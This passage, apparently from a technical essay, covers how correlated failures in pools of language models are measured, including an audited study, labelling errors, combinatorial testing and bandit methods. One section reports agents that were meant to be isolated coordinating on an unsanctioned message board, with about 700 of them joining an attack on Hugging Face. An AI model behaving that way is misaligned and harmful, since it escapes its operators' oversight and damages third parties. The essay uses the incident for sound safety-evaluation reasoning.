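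The operator also needs to know how often both models are wrong, which the 60% doesn't measure. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of tasks and both wrong on 2%. They give the same wrong answer on 1.2% of tasks (60% of 2%) and are both right on 82%. If the operator accepts matching answers and sends the rest to a person, 1.4% of the accepted answers will be wrong, compared with 10% for one model alone. The person would handle about one task in six. So agreement can be useful even when errors are strongly correlated, at least on tasks that the models usually get right.

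Pooling answers is much less useful on harder questions. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pooled 125 answers per question from five models on four sets of yes-or-no questions. No voting method consistently beat a single answer. On a small set of expert-level questions, accuracy was 5.7%, while guessing would have given 50%.

They also showed the models strings of random characters and asked for a letter from A to D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models picked the same letter more often than expected by chance. Shared knowledge or misconceptions can't explain that, so models from different companies may have similar habits that don't depend on what they know.

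Kim, Garg and colleagues found that the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even across companies, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were more distinct. Both could be right, because the first group looked at whether models gave the same wrong answer and the second at whether they failed the same tests. An operator can't assume that either result holds for a different kind of work.

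### The 67-model study and its audit

Chen's June 2026 paper seemed to provide the most direct evidence that current models fail on the same questions. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. According to the automatic grading, all 67 models got the same 17 problems wrong, a joint-failure rate of 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

Chen also used a standard statistical method to predict this rate from how often pairs of models were wrong together. The prediction was 2.1%, but the observed rate was about 2.5 times as high, and the gap grew as more models were added to the pool. Chen took this as a sign that all the models shared blind spots that comparing pairs couldn't reveal. Chen also reported joint failures on harder mathematics, programming and science questions.

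Chen later audited the results and published the corrections in September in an updated summary, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). All 17 joint failures turned out to be evaluation errors. One answer had been cut short. The other 16 were graded incorrectly, for example because the reference answer was written in a form that no model's response could match, such as "x=5" or "864 inches²".

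The other results changed too.

| Questions | Joint failures reported in June | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard, harder mathematics | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA, science questions without answer options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro, mixed subjects | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

Most of the ten science questions couldn't be answered without the answer options, so Chen screened out such questions. Each of the 54 remaining questions was answered correctly by at least one model, but under the strictest rule for combining the judges' verdicts, every model failed the same four. Reviewers considered the one remaining MMLU-Pro question ambiguous.

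The corrections also reduced how much a perfect router could gain. In June, the best single model scored 83.6% on MATH-500, and a perfect router would have added 11.2 percentage points. After the audit, the best model scored 98.8%, which left 1.2 points to gain.

Chen's ceiling and the proof about pairs still hold, since neither depends on the data. But the main evidence that current models share blind spots no longer holds. The corrected result, 0 of 330, doesn't show that joint failures never happen, because by the rule of three it is consistent with a rate of up to 0.9%. An operator with three models should also expect more joint failures than a pool of 67 would have, because each added model is another chance of a right answer.

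### How labelling errors become joint failures

A wrong reference answer makes every model that answers correctly look wrong. If the models' true joint-failure rate is low,

measured joint-failure rate ≈ true rate + share of tasks with a wrong label

Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of questions, independently, so all three are wrong on 0.1%. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, each model's measured error rate rises only from 10% to 10.9%, but the measured joint-failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. Adding more models lowers the true joint-failure rate but doesn't correct the reference answers, so eventually those errors account for almost all of the measured rate. This explains why the gap in Chen's first results grew with the size of the pool.

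Bad labels are common enough that they can affect how models rank. The Stanford AI Lab reports that up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, are flawed. After these were corrected, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place. OpenAI reviewed the 731 programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and flagged 286 as potentially broken.

They also cast some doubt on the studies of agreement. If a reference answer is wrong and two models both give the right one, the models appear to have made the same mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that on 53% of the mathematics questions where several models erred, they gave the same wrong answer, but some of those answers may have been right. This problem doesn't affect the results on random strings, which had no reference answers.

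Grading can also hide joint failures. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, gave 51,689 questions to four models and had a language model judge the answers. The judge found no fully correct answer for 17% of the questions. On general-knowledge questions, a length limit had cut off many answers, and the judge often marked down responses that gave the right letter. On medical questions, it gave full marks to some confident, well-written answers that were wrong.

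By the judge's count, all four models failed on 3.0% of the medical questions. The largest model alone chose the wrong letter about 16.7% of the time, so the true rate of joint failure could be several times the judge's figure, though it can't be much above 16.7%. Undercounting joint failures is worse for an operator than Chen's error, because it makes a dangerous pool of models look safe.

Both kinds of error are easier to correct once someone reads the answers, which takes an afternoon for seventeen questions. The operator can also look for hidden failures by having a person check a random sample of tasks that every model supposedly got right.

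### Conditions that have to coincide

In a joint failure, several models get the same task wrong. A failure can also happen only when several conditions occur together, none of which does harm alone. A payment program may correctly handle foreign suppliers, refunds and payments on the last day of the month, but fail on a foreign supplier's refund that day.

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined reported faults in systems including a web browser, a web server and medical devices. About two thirds of the failures in the medical devices needed only one condition to trigger them, compared with less than a third of those in the browser. Most of the rest needed two or three conditions together, and no failure examined needed more than six.

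That is encouraging, because testing combinations of up to six conditions is far easier than testing every complete configuration. Suppose a deployment has 20 settings, such as the model, language and customer type, each with five possible values. There are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, complete configurations. The table shows the number of smaller combinations.

| Conditions that must coincide | Combinations | Fewest tests that could cover them | Fewest tests if each combination needs 300 runs |
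|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 4,750 | 25 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 125 | 37,500 |
| 6 | 606 million | 15,625 | 4.7 million |

Each test of a configuration with 20 settings covers 190 pairs at once, so the third column is much smaller than the second. A real test plan would need somewhat more tests than this minimum.

The last column matters more for language models than for ordinary software, which usually fails whenever the right conditions coincide, so one run per combination is enough. A language model may fail only sometimes under the same conditions. By the rule of three, a tester needs 300 runs per combination to be fairly sure of seeing a failure that happens in 1% of runs.

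The limit of six conditions may not carry over to language models. Kuhn and colleagues studied faults that somebody had noticed and explained, and people are less likely to notice and explain faults that need more conditions. When tasks are open-ended, an operator also can't list all the conditions to test. But if most of a model's failures need only two or three conditions, testing every pair and triple of known conditions would still find a large share of the failures.

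### When one choice changes another's outcome

How much harm a failure does depends partly on the operator's own choices. In a bandit problem with interference, the loss from one choice depends on other choices, so the loss from a model's failure on a task is not a single fixed value.

Suppose one program reads invoices and another pays them. Reader X converts foreign amounts to dollars, while Reader Y leaves them in the original currency. Payer P pays the number it receives in dollars, while Payer Q converts the number to dollars first. These are the average losses per invoice.

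| | Payer P | Payer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Reader X | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Reader Y | $4.00 | $0.20 |

X and Q together convert the amount twice, and Y and P together don't convert it at all.

Separate learning algorithms can settle on the wrong pair. Suppose one algorithm chooses the reader and another the payer. If they start with X and P, changing only the reader raises the loss to $4.00, and changing only the payer raises it to $3.00. Each algorithm would therefore keep its choice, and they would never find the best pair, Y and Q.

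Random testing doesn't necessarily help. If the operator compares the readers while choosing the payer by coin toss, X loses $2.00 on average and Y loses $2.10. If the operator compares the payers while choosing the reader by coin toss, P loses $2.50 on average and Q loses $1.60. The operator would then pick X and Q, which lose $3.00 together.

With four pairs, an ordinary bandit algorithm works if it treats each pair as one option. This stops working for runs with many steps. In the earlier example of 20 steps with two possible models each, UCB1 would have to evaluate roughly a million combinations separately.

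The operator needs some idea of which choices affect one another. If the steps' losses simply add up, 21 numbers are enough. If any two steps can interact, each of the 190 pairs adds one number, for a total of 211. If only neighbouring steps interact, the total is 40. A method like LinUCB can learn these numbers by treating each step and each permitted pair as a feature.

The usual regret bound for linear methods grows roughly like d√T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of runs. With losses between 0 and 1 and constants left out, the bound over a million runs is about 1,000d in total, or d/1,000 per run.

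| What the operator assumes | Numbers to learn | Average regret per run |
|---|---|---|
| Only neighbouring steps interact | 40 | 0.04 |
| Any two steps may interact | 211 | 0.21 |
| Any combination may behave differently | about 1 million | about 1 |

The last row guarantees nothing. The first row is useful only if its assumption is true. For example, if the third step writes a file that the eighteenth step reads, a method based only on neighbouring steps will attribute the loss to the wrong steps. An operator can sometimes make the assumption true, for instance by letting each program read only the previous program's output.

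### Many agents acting together

In July 2026, that kind of separation failed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Tests of single agents could not have estimated this risk. Suppose such tests had shown that one agent in 10,000 starts an attack by itself. If 1,200 agents act independently, the expected number of attackers is 0.12, and the chance of ten or more is practically zero. Repeating the test a million times would make the estimate of 1 in 10,000 more precise, but it still would not measure what an agent does after reading a message from another.

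The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of agents. A group of 1,200 agents can form 719,400 pairs and about 287 million groups of three. The case for mixing models also depends on each model being good or bad independently of the others, and agents that can recruit one another are not independent, even if their developers are.

Contact between agents also changes how to count the evidence. An operator who treats each agent as a separate trial would record 700 failures in 1,200 runs, but those 700 agents had influenced one another, so their failures are closer to a single event. Likewise, if 1,200 connected agents finish a job safely, that may be closer to one success than to 1,200, and the upper limit on the failure rate from the rule of three would then be much higher.

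### Recording outcomes together

For ordinary failures, operators can measure joint failure quite cheaply. They can give every model in the pool the same 10,000 tasks, record which models fail on each task, and have a person read every task that all of them seem to fail. With three models at one cent a task, this costs $300 plus the reader's time. Separate failure rates, or even a complete set of pairwise correlations, cannot replace that record.

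Severe failures are too rare for this, but operators can start from tasks on which one model has already failed. Suppose a shared record contains 20 of B's severe failures, and an operator wants to pay invoices only when B and a second model both approve. The operator runs the second model on those 20 tasks in a test where no money moves. If it catches the error every time, it probably misses at most about 14% of such cases. B fails severely once in 200,000 tasks, so the two would fail together at most about once in 1.4 million tasks, which limits the expected loss to about seven cents a task.

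That loss is below nine cents, the threshold for the arrangement to be better than model A, and estimating it took 20 replayed tasks instead of 3.3 million clean ones. If the second model missed ten of the 20, the estimated loss would be 25 cents, and A would remain the better choice. The operator should also give B the same tasks again. If B now gets most of them right, its earlier failures were partly chance, and the second model's success on those tasks is weaker evidence of that model's judgment.

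The most informative test of interactions between agents is to run the same work with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents in a sealed environment and count the incidents. Ten times as many agents should cause about ten times as many incidents if agents cause them separately, and about a hundred times as many if each incident takes two agents. A roughly proportional increase would support using single-agent tests to estimate the failure payoff, at least up to the largest number tested. A steeper increase would mean that the operator has to estimate the failure payoff for the group as a whole and limit how many agents can reach one another.
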